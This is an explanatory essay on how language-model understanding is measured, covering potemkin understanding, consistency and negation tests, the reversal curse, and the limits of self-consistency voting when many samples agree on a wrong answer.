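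The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades that looked like prosperous settlements. Mancoridis and colleagues first ask why a few exam questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a small set of questions can rule out every misunderstanding. They call such a set a keystone set.

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, one with 5, 8 and 5, or any poem of three lines. If an examiner shows them a 5-8-5 poem, only people with the correct idea will reject it, so this one question is a keystone set. Now suppose a model accepts only 5-7-5 poems that don't mention the sea. It also rejects the 5-8-5 poem and passes the exam, although it has the wrong idea. Because people don't make this mistake, an examiner wouldn't think to test for it.

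In the formal version, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that gives each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings such that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

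$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ but differs from it elsewhere. Each string on which the two differ is a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. The sets would also be valid under the weaker condition that every interpretation a model can have is one that a person can have.

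The definition is strict, since a single misclassified poem among millions makes $f$ differ from $f^*$. It also assumes that a model classifies each string the same way every time, but a model that samples its answers may accept a poem once and reject it the next time.

### Failure rates after a correct definition

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers themselves marked the 224 definitions and judged 94.2% correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

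- To classify, a model had to decide whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
- To generate, it had to write an example that met extra conditions. One prompt could ask for an example that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
- To edit, it had to complete or change an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would be the level of chance, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. About 27% of the classifications were therefore wrong, compared with 40% of the generated and edited examples.

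*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, criticizes this scaling for making the results harder to interpret. It then mistakenly halves all three columns, so its rates for generating and editing are half what they should be. The conference version of the study gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, although the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

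The next table shows how the raw share of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, varies by domain.

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models classified game theory examples better than those from any other domain, but failed to generate most of the ones they were asked for. With psychological biases, they generated examples well but classified them badly. This suggests that the failures didn't come from missing concepts, because a missing concept should make a domain hard for every task.

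The details of the tasks explain some of this. In game theory, models had to build payoff tables that met set conditions, such as a 3 × 3 table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing) and no repeated numbers. This requires careful bookkeeping as well as understanding the concept. One of the listed conditions seems impossible to meet, because it requires all payoffs of both players in a symmetric game to be different numbers, but two players who choose the same action in such a game must receive the same payoff. This condition can have affected at most 7 of the 224 generated examples.

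For the psychological biases, models had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism. The correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous posts.

### From failures to missing concepts

The argument of Mancoridis and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion:

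1. People who can define a concept correctly understand it.
2. People who understand a concept can use it in concrete cases.
3. The models defined the concepts correctly but often failed to use them.
4. So models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, and exams designed for people are not valid tests of what models understand.

The claim that people who can define a concept can also use it is the easiest to dispute. The LessWrong critique points out that students memorize definitions to pass exams without understanding them, and that other people can give examples of a concept they can't define. Van Duijn and colleagues mention that knowing the rules of chess is much easier than playing out a few moves in one's head. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to a human control group, so we don't know how often people who can define an enthymeme (an argument with an unstated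 premise) can also write one to order. They do present failures that they believe no person who understood the concept would make. For example, GPT-4o stated the rule that any two sides of a triangle together must exceed the third, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. But these examples were selected, so they can't show how often people fail.

A definition may also be too weak a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a student who recites the quadratic formula may have to apply it a few times to show that they understand it. They therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and measured how often a model that passed then got ten more classifications right. The rate rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, so success on a few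 examples carries information that a definition lacks. Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that gets each question right 85% of the time meets it only about 20% of the time.

These objections weaken the comparison with people more than the finding about models. Even if people also recite definitions they can't apply, a model's correct definition is still poor evidence that it can use the concept. In *CORE* (2025), researchers took mathematics exercises that models had failed and asked the same models to describe the concept involved, such as linear independence. Most of the descriptions were accurate. Models may also have an unreliable grasp of the definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context but had trouble recognizing incomplete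 definitions and rejected some correct ones.

A model can also fail to use a concept because of a slip in execution. GPT-4o had stated the rhyme rule and, when asked, correctly said that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. It had the information it needed but didn't use it when filling in the blank. Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for such gaps between knowing and doing: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it without prompting, or represents the relevant information without connecting it to its choice of action.

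One way to choose between these explanations is to give the model help and see whether the gap closes. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) did this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge, such as predicting what the character would do. Help in the prompt and additional training each closed part of the gap. The improvement from prompting is better evidence that the model already had the ability, because training can create a new one. But a hint in the prompt may still supply part of the reasoning.

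More written reasoning did not remove the gap in the potemkin study. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the main test, failed at rates of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52, much like the other six models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the others date from 2024 or early 2025. There appears to be no published replication of the definition-and-use test on models released in 2026, so nobody knows how far these failure rates apply to current models.

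### Generating an answer and checking it

A model that misuses a concept may have a stable but wrong idea of it, or several conflicting ideas. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a separate test in which nine models each wrote five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a new query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. A model with conflicting ideas might give "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (words with similar but not identical sounds), then answer that they are not one.

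The incoherence score is again twice the error rate. Scores ranged from 0.02 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so the models contradicted themselves in 1% to 32% of cases. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, which is no better than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from wrong ideas. The figures for R1 suggest that incoherence is sometimes a minor factor. R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but failed 39% of the generation tasks in the main study. Either it had wrong ideas that it applied consistently, or the generation tasks had extra conditions, absent from the incoherence test, that caused it to make mistakes.

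The test by Mancoridis and colleagues belongs to a family that *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) had already defined. A generator query asks a model for an answer, and a validator query asks the same model whether that answer is correct. In the simplest version, the model is consistent if it says yes, so a model that always says yes gets a perfect score. The 2023 paper addresses the simple version's problems by adding randomness to one of the two queries. Mancoridis and colleagues ask for false instances as well as true ones, which also exposes a model that always says yes.

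The other correction is for chance. If two answers agree in a share $C$ of cases and guessing would make them agree in a share $p$, the adjusted score is

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The nine models agreed with themselves in 89% of cases on average, which gives a score of 0.78 when $p = 0.5$.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) applied tests of this kind to ten models and 491 concepts. The newest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from late 2025. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. Some models answered the original correctly and rewrote it correctly, but then failed to choose "none of the above".

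Mancoridis and Hitzig also repeated 200 of their tests five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs gave the most common result for that test, whereas five coin tosses would average 69%. Contradictions were about 6 percentage points less stable than agreements, but most of them recurred, so random slips can't account for them. The models might still be making systematic slips, such as losing track of a condition every time.

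People also show a gap between producing and judging. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports that psycholinguists treat producing and understanding language as related but distinct abilities, and that people tend to be better at understanding. Models can be better at producing. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes research in which GPT-4 and other models often gave wrong answers to questions about AI-generated text and images.

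### A statement and its negation

The simplest logical check is to ask a model about a statement and its negation, exactly one of which can be true. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

The wording of the second question may partly explain the contradiction. In English, "Is an albatross not an organism?" can invite agreement that it is one, and then "yes" is a sensible reply. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that such negations can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. It therefore also used paired forms such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that", which don't favor either answer. If a contradiction appears with one wording and disappears with the other,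 it is evidence of how the model handles that wording, but little evidence of what it knows about albatrosses.

The same check works for probabilities, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%. A model that gives a 70% chance of rain and a 45% chance of no rain has made a mistake, whatever the weather turns out to be. *JevBench* (2026) tested 21 openly released models against 50 laws of probability and choice. Most models gave the same answer to a question regardless of which other questions were in the same batch, but they often broke the rules for adding probabilities, especially with negations.

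### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on a fact in one direction often can't answer a question about it in the other. For example, a model trained on a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film may be unable to name her when asked who directed it. A person who learned that sentence could usually answer the question.

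*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on statements about invented celebrities. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that the pairs matched nothing in the models' earlier training. For some celebrities, the new training text always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description always came first. The models failed to generalize to the opposite order.

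A test of this kind must use a valid reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the usual summary of the curse, "A is B" and "B is A", is misleading because swapping the terms can make a true statement false. Every poodle is a dog, for example, but not every dog is a poodle. A valid reversal also inverts the relation, so "directed" becomes "was directed by".

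The cause seems to be how training stores facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training only on the forward direction gives the correct answer to the reverse question no advantage over wrong ones. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that the problem is the order of words in the training text, not a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training text contained both orders, accuracy was almost the same in both directions.

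More recent models still show the effect, but it is modest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct order and 74% in the reverse order. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models. The paper takes this as evidence that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question about the film's director lists Barrington's name, so a model could recall what it learned about her in the original order and check whether it matches the question. This explanation requires no reverse association and is at least as plausible.

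A reversal failure is good evidence that a model stored a fact as a sequence of words in a particular order. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability to reason, because a model can't draw an inference from a fact it fails to recall.

### Consistent errors

Repeated contradictions about a concept are evidence that a model lacks a stable grasp of it, provided the questions are clear. Agreement is harder to interpret, because answers can be consistent without being accurate. *JevBench* included a reference that ignored the question and gave every option the same probability. It scored higher on consistency than all 21 models, but its accuracy was at chance. Similarly, if a forecaster answers 50% to every question, the chances of rain and no rain always add up to 100%.

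A model can also be consistent because it has learned one error and repeats it. Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for signs of this in medicine. They measured how often each of ten models reproduced physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in a collection of clinical cases. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that the more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. They estimated that a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

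The evidence for this link is thin. The 440 data points come from only ten models, and after accounting for that, the association is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The link also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their twelve tests, which measures whether a model will write and then endorse an answer backed by incomplete reasoning. A high score on that test may reflect a tolerance for gaps in reasoning, which would lead quite directly to clinical mistakes. The study gives no support to the assumption that a consistent model is safer, though it doesn't show that consistency causes errors.

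Agreement between a model's answers is stronger evidence of reasoning when a model that was only reciting would probably have contradicted itself. If the training text states a fact in both directions, a model can recite both answers, so their agreement is weak evidence. Agreement between a model's definition of a concept and its verdicts on a dozen newly written examples is stronger evidence, especially if some of the examples look right but don't meet the definition. The tester also has to know which examples are valid, because a model that is wrong about what a haiku is can still apply its own definition consistently to all twelve.

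## Agreement among repeated answers and the effect of repeated wording

If a model gives the same answer to a question twenty times, it may have worked the answer out, recalled it, or made the same mistake each time. Agreement is evidence that the answer is correct only to the extent that wrong answers to the same question would have varied.

### Voting and scattered errors

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). In this method, the model answers a question several times at a temperature above zero, writing a chain of thought each time. A program then ignores the written steps and returns the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues reported gains on every task for all four models they tried. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy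 of Google's PaLM on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting among repeated answers assumes that wrong answers differ from one another. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that several lines of correct reasoning often lead to the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to go wrong in different ways. If so, the correct answer can win the vote even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. The correct answer then wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens in 85% of sets of ten samples.

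Now suppose that 40% of samples are right, 45% share one wrong answer, and the remaining 15% are all different. The table compares the two invented models, with ties settled at random.

| Samples | Correct answer wins: 30% right, errors all different | Correct answer wins: 40% right, 45% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 86% | 43% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4% |

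The model with the shared error is more accurate with one sample but much less accurate with 100. A few extra votes help it slightly because they eliminate the scattered errors. After that, more votes only make it more certain that the wrong answer, at 45%, will beat the correct one, at 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* states that accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples, but that can't be true of a question like this one.

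Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit on the accuracy of voting over repeated answers a modal ceiling. With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most common answer, so accuracy on a benchmark settles at the share of questions where that answer is correct. But pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, keeps rising with more samples. Bay and Yearick say the vote settles after a few dozen samples, though it takes far more when the top two answers are as close as 45% and 40%.

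### Effective sample size

Twenty samples that tend to be right or wrong together contain less information than twenty independent ones. If $r$ is the correlation between any two of them, $n$ samples are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent samples. The formula comes from the variance of an average, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. Score each sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the probability of a 1. The average of $n$ independent scores has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. With correlation, each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of samples adds a further $r\,p(1-p)/n^2$, so the variance is

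$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

Setting this equal to $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives the formula. With $r = 0.5$, 20 samples count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent samples. Adding more samples cannot raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/r$, which is 2.

The software draws new random numbers for each sample, so samples for a given question and prompt are nearly independent, and Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between them. Answers to the same question are correlated when a test covers many questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 15% of the time on the other half. If a tester doesn't know which half a question comes from and the first sample is wrong, the second will probably be wrong too. In this example $r$ is 0.49, so 20 answers to one question are worth about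 as much for estimating the model's overall accuracy as one answer to each of two questions.

Real correlations can be higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models classify the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the ten classifications were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. Twenty classifications would have raised the highest figure only to 1.89.

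The formula applies to averages, not to votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with a group of voters who sometimes all copy a single vote and otherwise decide independently. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and copying happens half the time. Then $r$ is 0.5, and the formula never counts the group as more than two independent voters. Two independent voters who settle ties with a coin are right 60% of the time, but a very large group of the copying voters is right about 80% of the time, because it is right 60% of the time when everyone copies and almost always when nobody does. A low effective sample size therefore means that the samples provide little information about the model's accuracy, but voting can still help.

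### Repeated wording

The opening of a chain of thought influences everything after it. Suppose a puzzle resembles a famous one, but one changed condition makes the famous answer wrong. If 80% of samples open with "This is a classic puzzle", and 90% of those go on to give the famous answer, then at least 72% of all samples share the same error. The phrase and the answer both come from the puzzle's resemblance to the famous one, so twenty such samples are no stronger evidence for the answer than one.

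Bay and Yearick mention that samples with a long common opening are more alike than samples that diverge early, but don't measure the effect. Shared wording doesn't always mean a shared error, since many correct solutions begin by letting $x$ stand for the unknown number. A tester learns more by checking whether samples that open differently reach the same answer, and can produce such samples by asking for another method or supplying a different first sentence.

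A model can also repeat itself within one sample, sometimes until it reaches the length limit. Each repetition becomes part of the model's input and tends to make another more probable, because training text contains many lists, choruses and tables in which a phrase that has already occurred several times is likely to occur again.

A low temperature makes it harder for a model to leave a loop in which it repeats the same sentence. Suppose a model can either repeat its last sentence or move on. Repeating starts with a score one point lower than moving on, and gains a point each time the sentence is repeated. After three repetitions, the chance of a fourth is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at a temperature of 0.5. Under greedy decoding, a model that has entered such a loop never leaves it. Repeating a sentence in a loop adds no evidence for its claim.

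Lowering the temperature also raises agreement between samples without changing the model. The toy model that named Canberra in 66.5% of samples at a temperature of 1 named it in 86.7% at 0.5. If its highest score had been for Sydney, the lower temperature would have raised agreement on the wrong city by just as much. Agreement figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is also given.

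Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether a model has finished reasoning once it gives the same answer several times in a row within a single chain of thought. They interrupted the chain at regular points and asked the model for its answer so far. On one mathematics problem, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 answered 37 ten times in a row, but gave the correct answer, 46, when the same chain ran to its end.

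Mo and colleagues examined 1,500 chains from one model and looked for the first point at which three consecutive answers agreed and contained no hedging word such as "wait". The agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains. In the first tenth of a chain, two differently worded requests at the same point produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. This suggests that the request itself produced many of the early answers. Ten identical answers of this kind are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because each request follows the same unfinished text with a little more added.

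### High agreement on wrong answers

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when the model's greedy answer is wrong and all 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, match it in meaning. They tested nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample than small models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

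Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors, including one that treats variation in meaning across samples as a warning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 for a Llama model's varying errors on the science questions and 0.46 for its self-consistent ones. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, because they selected errors with no variation, while correct answers usually vary a little. The trend with model size is more important, because if it continues, repeated sampling will be unable to reveal a growing share of the remaining errors.

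Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often answers with high agreement are wrong. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants collected 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, drawing 50 per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

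On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was right in only 52% of those, compared with 48% of all cases. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were right slightly more often. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but it was never higher than 0.59, and it was 0.20 for the full model on GPQA.

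The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions on 48 GPQA questions. The full model again agreed with itself more than the mini version did (89% against 82% on average), but each was right 48% of the time. A smaller check with newer models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement of three Claude models, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

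Ding also shuffled the answer options on 48 questions. When the order changed, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the margins of error overlap with so few questions. But GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement among repeated answers was therefore on the option's letter rather than its content. A preference for certain positions would explain this, and so would a memorized answer key, which no longer works when the options move.

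*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, two small models without reasoning training. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

These results are compatible because the losses are common but limited, while some of the gains are large. For example, a model might answer three questions correctly 20%, 20% and 40% of the time, with the correct answer being the most common one only on the third. A vote over many samples would then be right 0%, 0% and 100% of the time, which lowers accuracy on two of the three questions but raises the average from 27% to 33%. So voting does hurt most hard questions for these two models, but that count is a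 misleading guide to whether to vote. Llama's results are also weak evidence, since a single sample was barely better than guessing.

High agreement among a model's samples was not a reliable sign that the most common answer was right. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, that answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's accuracy was no lower when fewer than half its samples agreed (30.4%).

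The probabilities that the model gave to the option letters didn't help in choosing between samples either. Bahuguna looked at Qwen samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question. When the model wrote the answer letter in these samples, the typical odds of that letter over the next-best one were at least 780 million to one. The written steps had apparently settled the answer by then, so near-certainty about the letter doesn't show that the steps were right.

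Ding's and Bahuguna's papers are single-author preprints. A workshop accepted the first version of Bahuguna's paper, but its reviewers did not see the analysis of the option letters, which was added later. Ding notes that some GPQA questions are faulty, and a model that repeatedly gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key will look confidently mistaken.

### How much a fixed preference explains

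Samples could agree on a wrong answer because the model has a stable preference for that answer, or because something else links the samples within one run. In the preprint *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using Ding's data. For each question, they took one run of 50 samples in which the most common answer was wrong. They used the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model was right and how often it gave each wrong answer. They then simulated runs of independent answers with those probabilities, and compared the agreement in simulated runs in which the most common answer was wrong with the agreement in the real run.

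For the GPT-4.1 models, the fixed preference reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five openly released models under uniform conditions, and for those models the fixed preference reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks. This suggests that samples don't need to influence one another to agree on a wrong answer. A preference for that answer, present in every independent sample, is usually enough, as it was for the invented model with the 45% error.

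The part left unexplained for GPT-4.1 may arise because Ding's participants each wrote their own prompt, and a prompt can shift the preference for a whole run. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary from run to run, their simulation more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. All the GPT-4.1 data came from the course and all the open-model data from the uniform procedure, so the study can't show whether the models or the procedures caused the difference.

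Zhang and colleagues also don't identify where a preference comes from. Recitation is only one of several possible causes. A common misconception in the training text, a stored solution pattern or a tempting misreading of the question could each produce the same 45%.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, also a single-author preprint, found that reasoning models make less varied mistakes, even though a long chain of thought offers many places to go wrong. Comparisons of reasoning models with other models usually mix the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of thought from the same weights.

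The study tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off, and four models from other families for comparison. Each set-up answered each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples across the eight set-ups. Half of the samples belong to the comparison between Qwen3 with reasoning on and off.

Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the index is

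$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving the same answer and the other two each giving a different one. The two single answers add nothing to the index because neither has a match, so the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if all six were different. On multiple-choice questions, random errors also sometimes match, giving an index of about 0.33 when there are three wrong options. Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong answers.

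The table gives the results for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters. The last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
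| AMC | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The index rose with reasoning on all five benchmarks for both model sizes, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference and the ten comparisons were independent, the index would rise in all ten about once in a thousand tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the two models answered the same questions and come from one family.

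Part of the rise could have come from which questions were included. With reasoning on, the model gets fewer questions wrong, and those it still misses may have especially tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong answers in both settings. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine differences are clearly above zero individually, so the evidence depends on all nine being in the same direction.

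Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers on the open-ended benchmarks to between 43% and 65% of the earlier count. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer different answers anyway.

Voting matters most when the correct answer doesn't already have a majority. Reasoning reduced the share of such questions in all ten comparisons, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, as the last two columns of the table show. Reasoning also makes errors more concentrated and therefore harder to outvote, which should make voting less useful, but wrong answers could get the most votes on far fewer questions.

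The net effect on voting was small. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four set-ups with reasoning and by 3.5 points for the four without. The gain was smaller with reasoning because those models had far fewer errors left to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other benchmarks, it removed 16% with reasoning and 9% without. When only a minority of samples were right, voting chose the correct answer less often with reasoning (9.8% against 14.4%), but this difference could be due to chance. The study does not show that voting became less effective as errors became more concentrated.

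A high collision index doesn't show that a model is reciting, because correct reasoning from a misread question can also produce repeated wrong answers. Random arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, and a careful chain of thought can catch many of them. But a model that reasons correctly from the same misreading will reach the same wrong answer every time. Faulty answer keys could also raise the index, since a better model would agree more often on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

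### Uses of agreement

Disagreement among repeated answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If no answer gets more than 40% of the samples, then at most 40% of the samples are right, whatever the correct answer is. High agreement doesn't guarantee that any of the samples are right, because the most common answer can be wrong.

Agreement can also help decide how many samples to draw. Ding used samples already collected to simulate a rule that stops sampling as soon as a consensus forms. The rule needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50 and had the same error rate. It works even when agreement is a poor sign that an answer is correct, because it only has to predict the result of the full vote.

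Plain voting remains a reasonable way to choose an answer when nobody can check the samples directly. Althoubi tested seven voting methods that give more weight to samples with signs of confidence, such as high token probabilities, across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None was a statistically significant improvement on plain voting, mostly because the weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

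Testers have to measure how well high agreement predicts correctness for each model and type of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 80% of its high-agreement GPQA answers and 63% of all its GPQA answers, a much bigger difference than GPT-4.1's 52% and 48%. Agreement among answers to identical queries is very weak evidence of reasoning rather than recitation, because a model that has memorized an answer will also repeat it. A tester learns more by altering the question, for example by reordering the options.

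Asking a different model can expose an error that one model always makes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's results are less encouraging. When GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. These figures rest on only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and two models choosing among four options are more likely to agree than two models writing free answers. On one of the questions, all four models chose D while the answer key lists B, and the key may be wrong.

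## Temperature, many attempts and choosing the best answer

A vote uses every sample, but many people who tried GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, kept only the replies they liked.

### The GPT-3 interviews

Few people had direct access to GPT-3 that summer. Many others used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types a line and the model continues the story. A player who disliked a reply could discard it and generate another, which is called rerolling.

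One user wrote GPT-3 a prompt in which a father tells his son that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. In the first continuation, the father explained that a blarg is a hairy man with a big nose who likes pink underwear, and that a schminky is an ugly person with no sense of fashion or hygiene. The user took this as a sign of total understanding. Several rerolls then produced nonsense, and the user concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but was imitating a dumb human.

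The blarg answer is weak evidence even without the rerolls. It leaves out how the two groups are related, so the reader has to assume that every hairy man in pink underwear lacks a sense of fashion. The rerolls make the evidence even weaker, because if there were five, GPT-3 gave one acceptable answer in six, but anyone who saw only that answer would have put its success rate at 100%.

Rerolling has a larger effect in long conversations. Another user reported "amazingly coherent answers" with about one rerun for every four or five inputs. One rerun for every four inputs means discarding a fifth of the model's replies. If each reply has a 20% chance of being bad, only 11% of ten-reply conversations are free of bad replies without rerolling, but all of them are if the user rerolls every bad reply.

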